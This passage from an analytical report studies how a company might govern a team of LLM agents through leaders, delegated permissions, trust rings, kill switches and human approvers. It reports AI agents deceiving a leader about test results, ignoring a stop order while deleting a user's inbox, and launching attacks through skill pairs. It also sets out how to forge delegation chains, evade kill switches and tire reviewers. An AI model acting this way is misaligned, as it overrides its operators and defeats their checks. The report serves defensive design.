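Kwak's experiments suggest that the rules a leader follows matter too. A leader that chose at random from the same set of actions corrected 0.9% of wrong majorities, compared with 13.3% for the best style. Kwak also tried a language model that coordinated the team by writing its own messages, without rules for when to intervene. With Gemma, accuracy was 5.7 to 8.3 points lower than with the simple vote on all four kinds of task. The company should therefore write down when A should step in, rather than just telling it to lead.

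### An elected leader or an appointed one

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), groups of 8 or 20 agents shared a renewable resource, like the fish in a lake. In each of up to six cycles, every agent privately decided how much to take. The remaining stock was then multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to a maximum stock size. The simulation ended early if the stock ran out.

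With a full stock of 100 units and a growth factor of 2, eight agents can each take 6.25 units, and the remaining 50 will double back to 100. Any agent can gain by taking more, but the stock collapses if they all do.

In the groups with elections, four candidates proposed policies in each cycle and the other agents voted. The candidates had different assigned personalities, from altruistic to competitive. These groups harvested 55.4% more in total (the measure of welfare) and survived 128.6% longer than groups without a leader. Compared with groups under a permanent appointed leader, they harvested only 16.7% more and survived 35.5% longer.

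Appointed leaders raised welfare by about a third (1.554 / 1.167 = 1.33), so most of the improvement came from having a leader rather than from electing one. The remaining advantage of electing leaders depends on which leaders the researchers appointed, as the results for eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be honest show.

| Leader | Total harvest |
|---|---|
| None | 118 |
| Appointed, competitive | 101 |
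| Appointed, individualistic | 165 |
| Appointed, altruistic | 182 |
| Appointed, prosocial (values its own gain and the group's) | 221 |
| Elected, average | 179 |

A prosocial appointee did better than the average elected leader, while a competitive one did worse than no leader. The prosocial appointee also did better than the elected average when the agents could deceive each other, and in groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents. Elections helped mainly by keeping out competitive candidates, whom voters rarely chose. An election is therefore valuable when nobody knows which candidate is good, but it adds less if the company's trust scores already identify a good leader.

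The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of having a leader. Only the leader saw how much each agent had really taken, and it reported this to the group, so some of the benefit may have come from better information. The groups with elections also contained four agents with strong personalities, all of which took from the stock, and the competitive ones took a lot. Finally, the problem was greed, which the company's agents would face if they shared a limited computing budget but not when they are all trying to fix the same bug.

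### Where the gains and losses come from

A leader can catch mistakes before they reach the final result. Kim and colleagues found that agents left out facts they needed in 24.1% of cases in independent teams, 11.2% in decentralised teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. Contradictions were also most common in independent teams and least common in centralised ones. Most of the improvement came from having a peer or a leader check the work.

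Kim and colleagues also estimate from the agents' logs that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the increase in failed tasks. Measured by failed tasks, multi-agent teams had only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the error rate of a single agent.

A leader can also make sure the group listens to its best member. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that self-organising teams did up to 41.1% worse than their best member on machine-learning tasks, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. The agents averaged the expert's view with everyone else's, and did so more in larger teams. A leader with the authority to follow the expert could avoid this loss. But the averaging also made the teams more resistant to hostile members, and a leader that follows one agent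 gives up some of that protection.

However, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that the leader's context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once, must hold the state of the whole project. If A reads every log from C, D and E, it may run out of room, and if it reads only summaries, it may miss the mistake it was supposed to catch. Messages between agents also take time. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, centralised teams needed about 28 turns per task, while a single agent needed 7.

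The group can also lose its independent opinions, which can also happen when agents discuss a question before voting. If C, D and E read A's answer first and adjust theirs to match, the group has little more than A's opinion. Agachan and colleagues' writer showed a milder version of this problem. It complied with the manager's criticism without rethinking the analysis, even though it faced no penalty for refusing.

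### Which tasks suit a leader

A leader suits tasks that divide into separate parts, if somebody can check each part. In financial analysis, one agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third studies the effects on operations. In Minecraft, by contrast, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, laying out the materials and crafting the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting was necessary.

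Agachan and colleagues think that checking also explains why earlier studies disagreed. In those studies, hierarchies did better on reading comprehension, where a manager can easily check a short answer, while flat teams did better on commonsense and social questions. They advise ordering a revision only when a check fails, for example because a claim is false or a section is missing.

Replacing the company's encryption library is a good job for a group with a leader, because the agents can edit different files and run tests on each. Separate recommendations and a vote are a better way to choose the new library. A single agent should probably trace a bug that requires following one long chain of events.

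The strength of the model matters as well. Kim and colleagues found that, with equal budgets, extra agents tended to stop improving results once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of the tasks. As models improve, single agents will pass this level on more kinds of work. Dochkina's results suggest that strong models also need less direction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 3.5% better when agents chose their own roles than when roles were fixed, while GLM-5 did 9.6% worse.

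Training can improve leaderless groups too. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), agents learned to bid for the next action in a crafting game. They earned an average reward of 41.5, compared with 25.4 for the best of three other ways of coordinating the same agents. A fair test of leadership would therefore compare a trained leader with trained peers.

The company could run its own test by dividing repairs at random among A as leader, a randomly chosen leader and no leader, with the same token budget for each. But the test would need about 350 repairs under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 60% to 70%. At 50 repairs a month, that would take 21 months, and by then the company would probably have replaced the models behind its agents.

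## Delegated authority and its limits

Winning an election doesn't give A access to anything. Before A can replace the encryption library, somebody has to grant it permissions, and A has to pass some of them on to the other agents. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci and Lu, describes delegation as a principal permitting another party to act on its behalf. No automated system has authority of its own, so every permission has to come from a person or an organisation, directly or through other agents.

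A complete grant has a source, a scope, a duration and a way to revoke it. Suppose the head of payments gives A permission for two weeks to read all the company's code, edit the payment code and run tests. She is the source, the three activities are the scope, two weeks is the duration, and the company can revoke the grant early by cancelling A's credentials. If the grant had no end date, A might keep the permissions for years after finishing the job.

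Revocation can fail in several ways. Bucci and Lu point out that an agent may act at the moment somebody revokes its grant, which no design can fully prevent. Revocation can take longer to take effect in AgentMesh, where by default agents can rely on an earlier identity check for 15 minutes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of "orphaned instances", agents that keep running after their supervisor has stopped. If the company shut A down, C might keep editing the payment code under A's old plan.

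### A chain from the head of payments to E

In Microsoft's AgentMesh, an agent can delegate only permissions it already has, a rule called attenuation. For example, an agent with "read:\*", which covers reading everything, may pass on "read:payments" but never "\*", which covers every action.

In this illustration, C asks E to read part of the payment code and explain what it does.

| Step | Permissions | Trust ceiling |
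|---|---|---|
| Head of payments to A | read:\*, write:payments, run:tests | 900 |
| A to C | read:payments, write:payments | 650 |
| C to E | read:payments | 650 (C asked for 700) |

The trust ceiling caps the score of the agent that receives the grant, and it can't be higher than the ceiling of the agent that sets it. C requested a ceiling of 700 for E, but C's own ceiling is 650, so E's is also 650. C has a score of 600 and can gain only 50 more points. E has a score of 300, so the ceiling doesn't affect it yet. AgentMesh sets ceilings when one agent creates another, and this example also applies them to existing agents.

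Suppose E finds a mistake in the code and tries to correct it. The request fails because E has "read:payments" but not "write:payments". C could solve this by passing on its own write permission. But if C tried to let E edit the login system, AgentMesh would have to reject the grant, because C does not have that permission itself. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a design that ties each grant to a purpose, has a similar example. An agent that summarises confidential contracts tries to let its helper send text to an outside web address, and the system rejects the grant before the helper starts work.

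Each link between two agents contains the delegating agent's signature, a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the link's contents) and the previous link's hash. If somebody later changed A's grant to C, its hash would change and no longer match the one stored in C's link to E. A chain can have up to five links by default, although a separate limit lets agents create other agents up to ten levels deep.

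Microsoft intends the ceiling to stop "trust washing", in which an agent creates a helper with a better score than its own, but the ceiling is optional and doesn't depend on the parent's score. New agents start at 500, so E, with a score of 300 and a ceiling of 650, could create a helper with a higher score than its own. Microsoft could prevent this by capping each helper's score at its parent's current score.

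Attenuation also doesn't ensure that E gets only what it needs. C could give E permission to edit the payment code just to avoid a second request. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "meta-permissions", which control what an agent may pass on. C may be good at editing payment code but a poor judge of who else should edit it, so the head of payments could let C edit the code but not pass on that permission.

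### What the delegating agent still owes

Permissions don't record what C has promised to do, or what A has to do if C fails. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses commitment records for this. A record states the result A wants, how to check it, and C's permissions, budget and deadline. C has no duty to do the work until it accepts. A has to manage the request from the start and remains responsible for monitoring the work until C finishes or the commitment ends.

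If C passes part of the work to E, the two create another record, and C still owes A the whole result. If E fails, C can close E's commitment and find a replacement without involving A.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the records on tasks involving several online services and deliberate failures. They divided the tools among the agents so that no agent could finish alone. With GPT-5.4, their system scored 72.8, compared with 66.5 for the best of ten alternatives. The score fell to 60.4 without the delegating agent's responsibilities and to 50.4 without the receiving agent's. On programming problems that one agent could solve alone, the system scored 97.0 and the best alternative scored 98.5, so the records seem to help mainly when agents depend on each other. The groups had no central leader, and the gain might be smaller in a group where A already tracks everyone's work.

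For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues add "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a human for renewed authority. Accepting liability means little unless the agent has a bond or a sponsor who can pay.

### From scores to permissions

A grant lists what an agent may do, and the agent's score can limit this further. Microsoft's hypervisor applies these limits through four execution rings, named after the privilege levels of computer processors.

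| Ring | Actions | Default requirement | Files and network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Administration, such as changing the hypervisor's settings | A human engineer's approval | Unrestricted |
| 1 | Irreversible changes | Score above 0.95 and consensus | Unrestricted |
| 2 | Fully or partly reversible changes | Score above 0.60 | Approved files and addresses |
| 3 | Reading only | None | No direct access |

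Deleting the only backup therefore belongs in Ring 1, and an edit that the company can undo belongs in Ring 2. This sorting makes sense for changes but works badly for secrets. Reading customers' card numbers changes nothing, so it falls in Ring 3 with the least trusted agents, although nobody can undo a leak. The list of permissions has to keep those agents away from the card numbers.

An agent can also request a temporary promotion, which lasts five minutes by default and one hour at most. Promotion to Ring 2 requires a score of 0.50, and promotion to Ring 1 requires 0.85 and an attestation from the agent's sponsor. The next table applies these rules to the company's agents, using their AgentMesh scores divided by 1,000. It also shows the rings in *Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), a Microsoft blog post by mosiddi.

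| Agent | Score | Ring in the April post | Ring in the May specification | Temporary promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 2 | Ring 1, with attestation |
| B | 0.80 | 1 | 2 | None |
| C | 0.60 | 2 | 3 | Ring 2 |
| D | 0.40 | 2 | 3 | None |
| E | 0.30 | 3 | 3 | None |

The two documents differ most on whether a score can earn an agent full access to the system (Ring 0). In the April post, a score of 900 gave an agent this access, including the power to change the system's policies. An agent could have earned 900 points on routine work and then loosened the rules that limited it. The May 2026 specification never grants Ring 0 on the basis of a score. The post describes its thresholds as configurable, so a company that adopted them in April should check which ones it still uses.

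Under the specification, C can't use the editing permission it received from A, because its score is exactly 0.60 and has to be above 0.60. D can't run the tests either, since agents in Ring 3 can't start other programs. The company would have to lower the thresholds or rely on temporary promotions.

The lower threshold for a temporary Ring 1 promotion is reasonable, because the sponsor has agreed and the promotion lasts only five minutes. But that is long enough to delete a database, and at the default limit of 50 requests a second, A could make 15,000 requests. The promotion also covers the whole ring, although A may need it for only one action. The head of payments could limit the danger by approving only a named action, such as deleting the old encryption keys.

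Promotion to Ring 2 needs no attestation, and the specification only forbids a new promotion while another is active. C could therefore request a new promotion every hour and keep editing all day. If the company is content with that, it could lower the threshold instead.

### Raising and lowering authority

Each ring uses the same score threshold for promotion and demotion. One success can raise C's total from 600 to 615, and one failure can lower it to 590 (see the section on scoring). C could therefore gain and lose the right to edit several times in a day.

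Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, studied a rule that treats the two directions differently. It first calculates how ready an agent is to hold authority:

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

Each of the three inputs is between 0 and 1. Boundaries at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 divide readiness into six levels, from 0 to 5. If A has a trust value of 0.9, a stability of 0.8 and a risk of 0.3, its readiness is 0.45 + 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.63, which is level 3. Shihab and colleagues attach no permissions to the levels, so the company would have to decide what each one permits.

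To rise by one level, an agent needs three readings in a row that are at least 0.05 above the top of its current level. Agent A needs readings of at least 0.70, which it couldn't reach at its present trust and stability even if the risk fell to zero. No agent can rise to level 5, because that requires readings of at least 0.85 and a perfect agent scores 0.80.

Authority falls much faster. If readiness drops by more than 0.10 in one step, the agent immediately moves down to the level that matches its new readiness. For example, if A's trust fell from 0.9 to 0.6, its readiness would drop to 0.48 and it would move to level 2.

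The difference exists because too much authority can lead to damage that nobody can undo, while too little usually just delays the work. Requiring several good readings also prevents an agent from being promoted on the basis of one lucky result.

Shihab and colleagues simulated 100 agents whose readings declined for 20 steps and then recovered. They compared this asymmetric rule with a symmetric one, which required three readings in a row for both promotions and demotions. When the decline was sudden, the asymmetric rule lowered authority immediately, two steps before the symmetric one. After the recovery began, the first promotion took an average of 10.7 steps under the asymmetric rule and 17.1 under the symmetric one. This may be partly because agents that had fallen further needed less readiness to rise again.

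The next table shows for how many of the 20 steps the agents had more authority than their readiness justified.

| Length of the decline | Asymmetric rule | Symmetric rule | Authority never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 |
| 5 steps | 18.9 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| 10 steps | 18.2 | 10.3 | 17.9 |
| 20 steps | 15.9 | 9.9 | 15.4 |

When the decline was gradual, the asymmetric rule did about as badly as leaving authority unchanged, because it reacts only to the speed of a fall. If A's trust slipped by 0.05 at each step, its readiness would fall by only 0.025. A would still be on level 3 when its trust had reached zero and its readiness 0.18, which corresponds to level 0. Shihab and colleagues suggest also demoting agents whose readiness is too low for their level, however slowly it fell, but they haven't tested this. The company should add this rule anyway, since an agent's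 work can get worse slowly, for example as the code changes and its instructions go out of date.

The rule can also give different authority to agents in the same condition. In one example, two agents with a readiness of 0.536 ended on levels 0 and 3 because they had started there. The simulations used artificial readings and no language models. The results show how the rule responds to given readings, but not whether a company could measure an agent's trust, stability and risk well enough to use the rule.

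### Graduated authority

Rings and readiness levels are both forms of graduated authority, which Tomašev and colleagues propose for delegation between agents in general. Low-trust agents face strict limits, such as a cap on the value of each transaction and compulsory oversight, while agents with a strong reputation work with minimal intervention. In high-stakes work, even reputable agents hold each permission only for the duration of the task, and it may need human approval.

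The main argument for graduated authority is that human attention is scarce. If a supervisor checked A's work as closely as E's, she would have less time for E, which makes more mistakes. Graduated authority also lets newcomers build a record on tasks where mistakes do little harm. Tomašev and colleagues add that agents have a reason to behave reliably if a damaged reputation means they get less work later, although that depends on whether a language model responds to such incentives.

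A leader's approval limit shouldn't rise just because it has the highest score. In an invented example, agent E can approve refunds of up to $50 and wrongly approves 5% of them, while agent A wrongly approves 1%. For refunds at the limit, E loses the company an average of $2.50 each. A could have a limit of $250 for the same average loss. With a limit of $5,000, A would lose an average of $50, 20 times as much as E, even though its error rate is a fifth of E's.

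If the company stops checking A's refunds, it also stops learning how reliable A is, just when A's mistakes become most expensive. It should keep checking a random sample of A's decisions, including some of the largest.

### Does narrowing make authority safe?

A chain is not necessarily safe just because authority can only shrink along it. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that if C can do only what A can, and E can do only what C can, then E can't do anything that A can't. The same holds for a chain of any length. In the proof, duties can only grow, so a requirement to get human approval can't disappear along the way. AgentMesh's written rules for chains narrow only permissions. *Mandato* (2026), a design for signed mandates, also protects such duties, so if A needs confirmation for an action, C can't do it automatically.

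The proof assumes that permissions state exactly what they allow, that the software can check them, and that agents do not spend the same allowance twice. If A has a computing budget of $100 and gives C and D $100 each, neither exceeds A's limit, but together they can spend $200. *Access Control for Agentic AI* also finds that systems lack a shared vocabulary for permissions, so "write:payments" might mean editing the payment code at one company and sending money at another.

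Limits can also get lost when agents pass on instructions in their own words. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a lead agent that summarises a user's task for a helper, which then uses a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. If the user asked for a read-only check, the summary might omit that limit, and nothing in the credential would make the tool refuse an edit. The paper describes attenuation as an idea shared by a few early sources, not yet a consensus.

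Even if all the assumptions hold, the proof shows only that E has no more authority than A, not that A's authority is harmless or that agents use their permissions separately.

### Harmless permissions that combine

Suppose agent C can read customer records but has no network access, while agent D can contact an outside server but can't read the records. If C sends D a record in a message and D uploads it, each agent has stayed within its permissions, but together they have leaked customer data. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that checking agents one at a time can't rule this out. The smallest example needs two harmless abilities and a forbidden one that requires both.

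In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) looked for such combinations among skills, the add-on packages that give agents new abilities. They collected 1,520 skills from a public registry, of which 651 passed individual checks. An automatic scanner flagged 22% of the 211,575 pairs these formed. After a human reviewed a sample of 200 flagged pairs, Wang and colleagues estimated that about 18% of the flags were real risks and projected that about 4% of all the pairs are risky. Ten skills form 45 pairs, so an agent with ten skills picked at random from this set would have almost two risky pairs on average.

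Models differ in whether they use a risky combination of skills. In one test with a pair of skills that could download and run a harmful program, Claude Haiku 4.5 began the attack in all 39 trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused.

Narrowing gives some protection here. If C and D received all their permissions from A, they can do nothing together that A couldn't have done alone, including leaking the record. The mistake was to give A both permissions, and dividing them between two agents only makes it harder to notice. But if C and D have permissions from different sponsors, they can do something together that no single person approved. The company therefore has to check the combined permissions of all agents that exchange messages, as well as each delegation chain.

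Another solution, used in *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), is to attach to each piece of data a list of places where it may go. A summary of a customer record keeps the record's limits, and a report that combines two sources may go only where both could. D's upload would fail even though D has permission to use the network. This works only if the lists are right and the software can track where the data goes. A summary stays restricted even if it contains nothing private, so somebody would need the authority to release it.

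### A member that borrows the leader's authority

Agent E can't release new code, but agent A can if it has a temporary promotion. E tells A that the tests have passed, although they failed, and that the release is overdue, so A releases the code. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. E might be malicious, or it might have read a false instruction that an attacker hid in a document.

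Attenuation doesn't help, because it limits the permissions that A passes down to E, whereas E's request goes up to A. The release system receives a request from A, which has the necessary permission. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes language models as especially prone to this because they tend to accept instructions. Attenuation does stop E from creating a new agent to release the code, because the new agent can't have a permission that E lacks.

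The company could require both A and the agent that made the request to have the permission. That would stop E, but it would also stop A from acting on honest requests, and part of a leader's job is to do things that members can't. *DelegateGuard*'s purposes are less restrictive. They could limit A's permission to releasing the new encryption library, so E couldn't use A to release anything else. E could still lie about the tests for that library, so A should get the results directly from the test system. For an irreversible release, Tomašev and colleagues would add human approval, though a human who relies on E's report could make the same mistake as A.

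### A signature that nobody checks

AgentMesh's chain check is supposed to confirm that each delegating agent signed its link, but under the specification, the software skips the signature and continues if it doesn't have that agent's identity on file. An attacker who controls E could therefore invent an agent called X and write a chain in which X gives E permission to edit the payment code. The signature can be nonsense because nobody has X's key to test it. The hashes don't prevent this, since anyone can compute them and they reveal only changes to an existing chain, not who wrote it. To fill in the sponsor, the attacker only has to enter the head of payments' email address.

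A separate check against AgentMesh's central registry would catch this, because X isn't registered. The attack works only if a developer relies on the chain check alone. Microsoft calls the signature check "compatibility-mode", so the exception may exist for agents whose keys aren't available yet. It still conflicts with the specification's principle of refusing anything that can't be verified, which Bucci and Lu also recommend.

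Under the stricter rule in *AGENTCAP* (2026), a chain is valid only if every link and the original grant are valid at the time of the check, and the software never relies on an earlier result. This would sometimes reject an honest agent, such as one from a supplier whose key hasn't arrived, but for the payment code a short delay is better than accepting a forged grant. The check is also fast enough to run every time, since *Access Control for Agentic AI* cites a system that verifies chains in about 0.22 milliseconds per link.

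Even when every signature is genuine, an agent can pass on a permission it never received. AgentMesh's rules for chains compare each grant with the permissions that the same link lists for the delegating agent, but don't require that list to match what the agent received in the previous link. C could sign a link that falsely lists permission to edit the login system and pass that permission to E. The registry check would also catch this if the registry has an accurate list of C's permissions. The company should therefore run both checks before any edit and refuse the request if a key is missing.

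## Human supervisors as the fallback

Permissions and rings limit what an agent can do alone. Some decisions are beyond every agent's authority, and a human has to make them. If agents called someone whenever they were unsure, the company would not have enough people to respond. It therefore has to define in advance which events require a human and what happens if nobody answers.

### When to call a human

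Microsoft's hypervisor specification has no rule for failed elections or disputed orders. The table is an illustration of a complete policy for the company.

| Event | Whom to call | What they see | What they may decide | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent qualifies as leader | Engineer on call | All scores and the reasons for recent changes | Lead the group, appoint a temporary leader or stop the work | Members finish reversible tasks and start no new ones |
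| An election fails | Engineer on call | The votes and the state of the network | Choose a qualified candidate or repeat the election | The same |
| The leader's score collapses | The leader's sponsor and the engineer on call | The failures, recent orders and active permissions | Reinstate the leader, remove it or undo its work | The leader stays suspended, and B takes over if it qualifies |
| Members dispute an order | The person in charge of the affected system | The order, the objections and the test results | Confirm, change or cancel the order | The order waits while other work continues |
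| An action is irreversible | Two people who know the affected system | The exact action, what it would destroy and what backups exist | Approve, change or refuse it | The software refuses it |

The first event can happen when nothing is wrong. Agents in AgentMesh lose points while idle, so after a five-day holiday A would have 660 and B 560. If a leader needs 700, no agent qualifies. An engineer who sees only the scores might spend the morning looking for a fault, but if she also sees that inactivity caused the drop, she can appoint A within a minute.

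Disputes need a limit, because a faulty member could otherwise stop the whole group by objecting to everything. Only the disputed order should wait. But language models tend to comply and may never object, so the software could also open a dispute itself, for example when A orders a release even though the tests have failed.

The last column matters because supervisors sleep, travel and miss messages. *SARC* (2026), a framework for enforcing rules on agents while they run, requires every escalation rule to state how long the action stays reversible. If no human responds within that time, the system refuses the action. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also recommends refusing by default when supervisors are unreachable.

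Refusing a request can sometimes be unsafe. Suppose A has moved half of the payment code to the new encryption library and needs approval for the rest. If the two halves can't read each other's data, stopping there would stop payments from working. The company should approve the whole change before it starts and have a tested way to reverse it. Similarly, if an attacker is copying customer records and A asks to disconnect the server, refusing would let the attacker continue. The company could authorise A in advance to disconnect the server, because it is easy to reconnect.

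### The human checks in Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft reserves Ring 0, the highest privilege level, for actions that a human site reliability engineer has attested. The hypervisor refuses all Ring 0 requests through its normal interface, and the engineer has to confirm them through a separate channel. An agent that gained control of the normal interface still couldn't approve its own request. Microsoft doesn't specify what the engineer should check before attesting.

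The example policy in mosiddi's post requires two approvals within 30 minutes for deletions and for changes to the live system. The policy matches tool names, so it covers any tool whose name starts with "delete\_" but not one called "drop\_table". A second layer of the software tries to detect destructive intent however the agent words its request. mosiddi tells companies to adapt the sample rules before using them. The post doesn't specify what happens if the second approval doesn't arrive within 30 minutes. The company should refuse the action in that case and require the two approvals to come from different people.

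The toolkit's kill switch stops an agent in an emergency, for example when its behaviour changes suddenly or an operator orders it. It first tries to hand the agent's unfinished steps to a registered substitute. If the handoff fails, it marks the steps to be undone. This works well after a crash, but if an attacker had taken over the stopped agent, the substitute could finish the attacker's work, so a human should review the steps before the handoff.

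A recorded kill also doesn't mean the agent has stopped. To stop A, the hypervisor calls a termination function, which by default has five seconds to respond. If the function is missing, crashes or takes too long, the hypervisor still records the kill, but with a field called "terminated" set to false. A supervisor who saw the record but missed that field would think A had stopped.

The specification also makes a second attempt harder, because the hypervisor must remove the agent and its substitute from the kill switch's register after every kill attempt, even a failed one. A could therefore keep running without being registered for another kill. The company should keep A registered until it has confirmed that A has stopped, and cancel A's credentials separately. The company can't rely on quarantine instead, because Microsoft acknowledges that the reference software doesn't enforce quarantine.

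### How many agents one person can supervise

Suppose the company grows to 200 agents, each taking 12 consequential actions an hour. The agents escalate 2% of these actions, and a supervisor needs 3 minutes for each case.

cases per hour = 200 × 12 × 0.02 = 48

work per hour = 48 × 3 = 144 minutes, or 2.4 full-time supervisors

The number of agents per supervisor is called the span of control, and here it is 200 / 2.4, or about 83. If each case took 10 minutes, the span would fall to 25 and the company would need eight supervisors.

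Two supervisors can handle only 40 cases an hour, so the backlog would grow by 8 every hour. By the end of an eight-hour day, 64 cases would be waiting, and a new one would wait more than an hour and a half. Three supervisors can keep up on average, but cases don't arrive evenly. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and varying case lengths, about 9% of cases would wait more than 10 minutes with three supervisors, compared with about 0.1% with four. The fourth supervisor would seem idle much of the time but would matter when an action can be reversed for only 10 minutes. If the agents also worked nights and weekends, keeping three supervisors on duty would take about 13 employees.

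With its original five agents, the company would have about one case an hour, which an engineer could handle alongside her other work. It would still need someone to cover for her at night.

The number of supervisors needed depends most on the share of actions they review, here 2%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one system needed people to review 29.6% of its work and the other needed 39.2%. If the company had to review 29.6% of its agents' actions, it would need about 36 supervisors.

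IMDA describes a software company, Dayos, whose agent handles 60% of IT requests without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%. People therefore spend time on 40% of requests. A request can involve many small actions, so human involvement in 2% of actions might still be realistic.

*The CASE Framework* (2026) argues that human oversight can't keep up with growing numbers of agents unless tools such as automatic sorting and summaries help each supervisor cover more of them. Escalating only 2% of actions lets a supervisor cover 50 times as many. But out of 2,400 actions an hour, 2,352 then go ahead without a human, so the escalation rule has to reliably select the actions that need human review.

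### Approval fatigue

The calculation assumes that the supervisor judges the 48th case as carefully as the first. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tested a similar assumption on 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient toward all code.

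Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who became more approving also commented less. But better code would produce the same pattern, since there would be less to criticise. The study did not measure code quality directly, so it doesn't show that reviewers missed more mistakes.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, avoided this problem by deciding in advance which actions were wrong. In a simulated day, 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action still allowed 40.3% of these seven actions. Most of them allowed a seemingly harmless call to the airport to confirm a flight, but they also allowed 32%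 of the other six.

A second group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" 81% of the time, which left the decision for later. They received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, yet 60% of the actions that went beyond the task were still carried out. The study took about 11 minutes, so long-term fatigue can't explain these results. People approve plausible requests even when they aren't tired, and sending them fewer requests doesn't necessarily make them more careful.

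Requiring a second approval might halve the share of actions beyond the task that are approved. These figures suggest that two people from the first group, judging independently, would both have approved about 20% of those actions. They would still both have approved 78% of the airport calls, because a second person helps least when a request looks harmless to almost everyone. The results might be better with experienced engineers, or worse if approvers could see each other's decisions.

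Some users stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, in some cases because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

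*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of reviewers who tire to show that escalating more cases can make a group less safe. In an invented example, the agents attempt 10 dangerous actions an hour. A narrow rule escalates 48 cases, including 8 of the dangerous ones, and the supervisors stop 90% of those, or 7.2. A broader rule escalates 120 cases, including all 10 dangerous ones, but the rushed supervisors stop only 60% of those, or 6. A company can't assume these numbers apply to its own staff, but it can measure how many bad requests its supervisors catch at different workloads.

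An attacker could also deliberately tire reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. A limit on requests per agent would help, and an agent that suddenly exceeded it would warrant a check.

### Does a human fallback make the hierarchy safe?

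A human fallback makes a hierarchy of agents safe only if the human is there in time, understands the case, is able to disagree and can enforce their decision. People often defend these hierarchies by pointing out that a human can always step in, but even if each condition held in 90% of the cases where the previous ones did, all four would hold in only 66% of cases.

Timing is easiest when the software holds an action until someone approves it. The supervisor may delay the work, but nothing happens before she decides. Timing is much harder when the software calls her only after the leader's score falls. A's score falls slowly even if A fails every task, so the engineer might get the call hours after the first bad order. The company could call her sooner by setting an alarm for several failures in a row, but this would cause more false alarms.

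Supervisors can struggle to understand a request even when they have plenty of time. Suppose A asks to delete 14 old encryption keys and describes them as unused. That may be true of the current code, but an old backup might still need one of the keys. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies this as a new problem with approving agents' actions, because the information needed to judge an action may be somewhere else. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which 36 people supervising a coding agent missed hidden defects but were still confident. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults.

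Clearer requests help supervisors. Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's examples, explains complex commands in plain language, including their side effects. But an explanation written by A can repeat A's mistake. For the encryption keys, the software should check the backups itself and show the supervisor the result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human supervision works only if people can independently see what the agents are doing. That may become more difficult, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

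A supervisor who understands the case may still feel unable to refuse. If the head of payments has promised customers a release by Friday, she has a reason to approve A's request on Thursday. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reported sometimes skipping reviews under time pressure. Someone without a stake in the deadline would find it easier to refuse but would probably know less about the payment system, so there is a case for having one of each as approvers. It also helps if supervisors can change a request, because refusing the whole plan over one bad step is wasteful.

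Finally, the system has to enforce the supervisor's refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. This is useful if A can finish the task without the forbidden file. But if the supervisor refuses to let A delete the keys, A might overwrite them instead or ask E to delete them. The system should therefore protect the keys from every agent and every tool, because an instruction to A isn't enough. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and ignored her order to stop.

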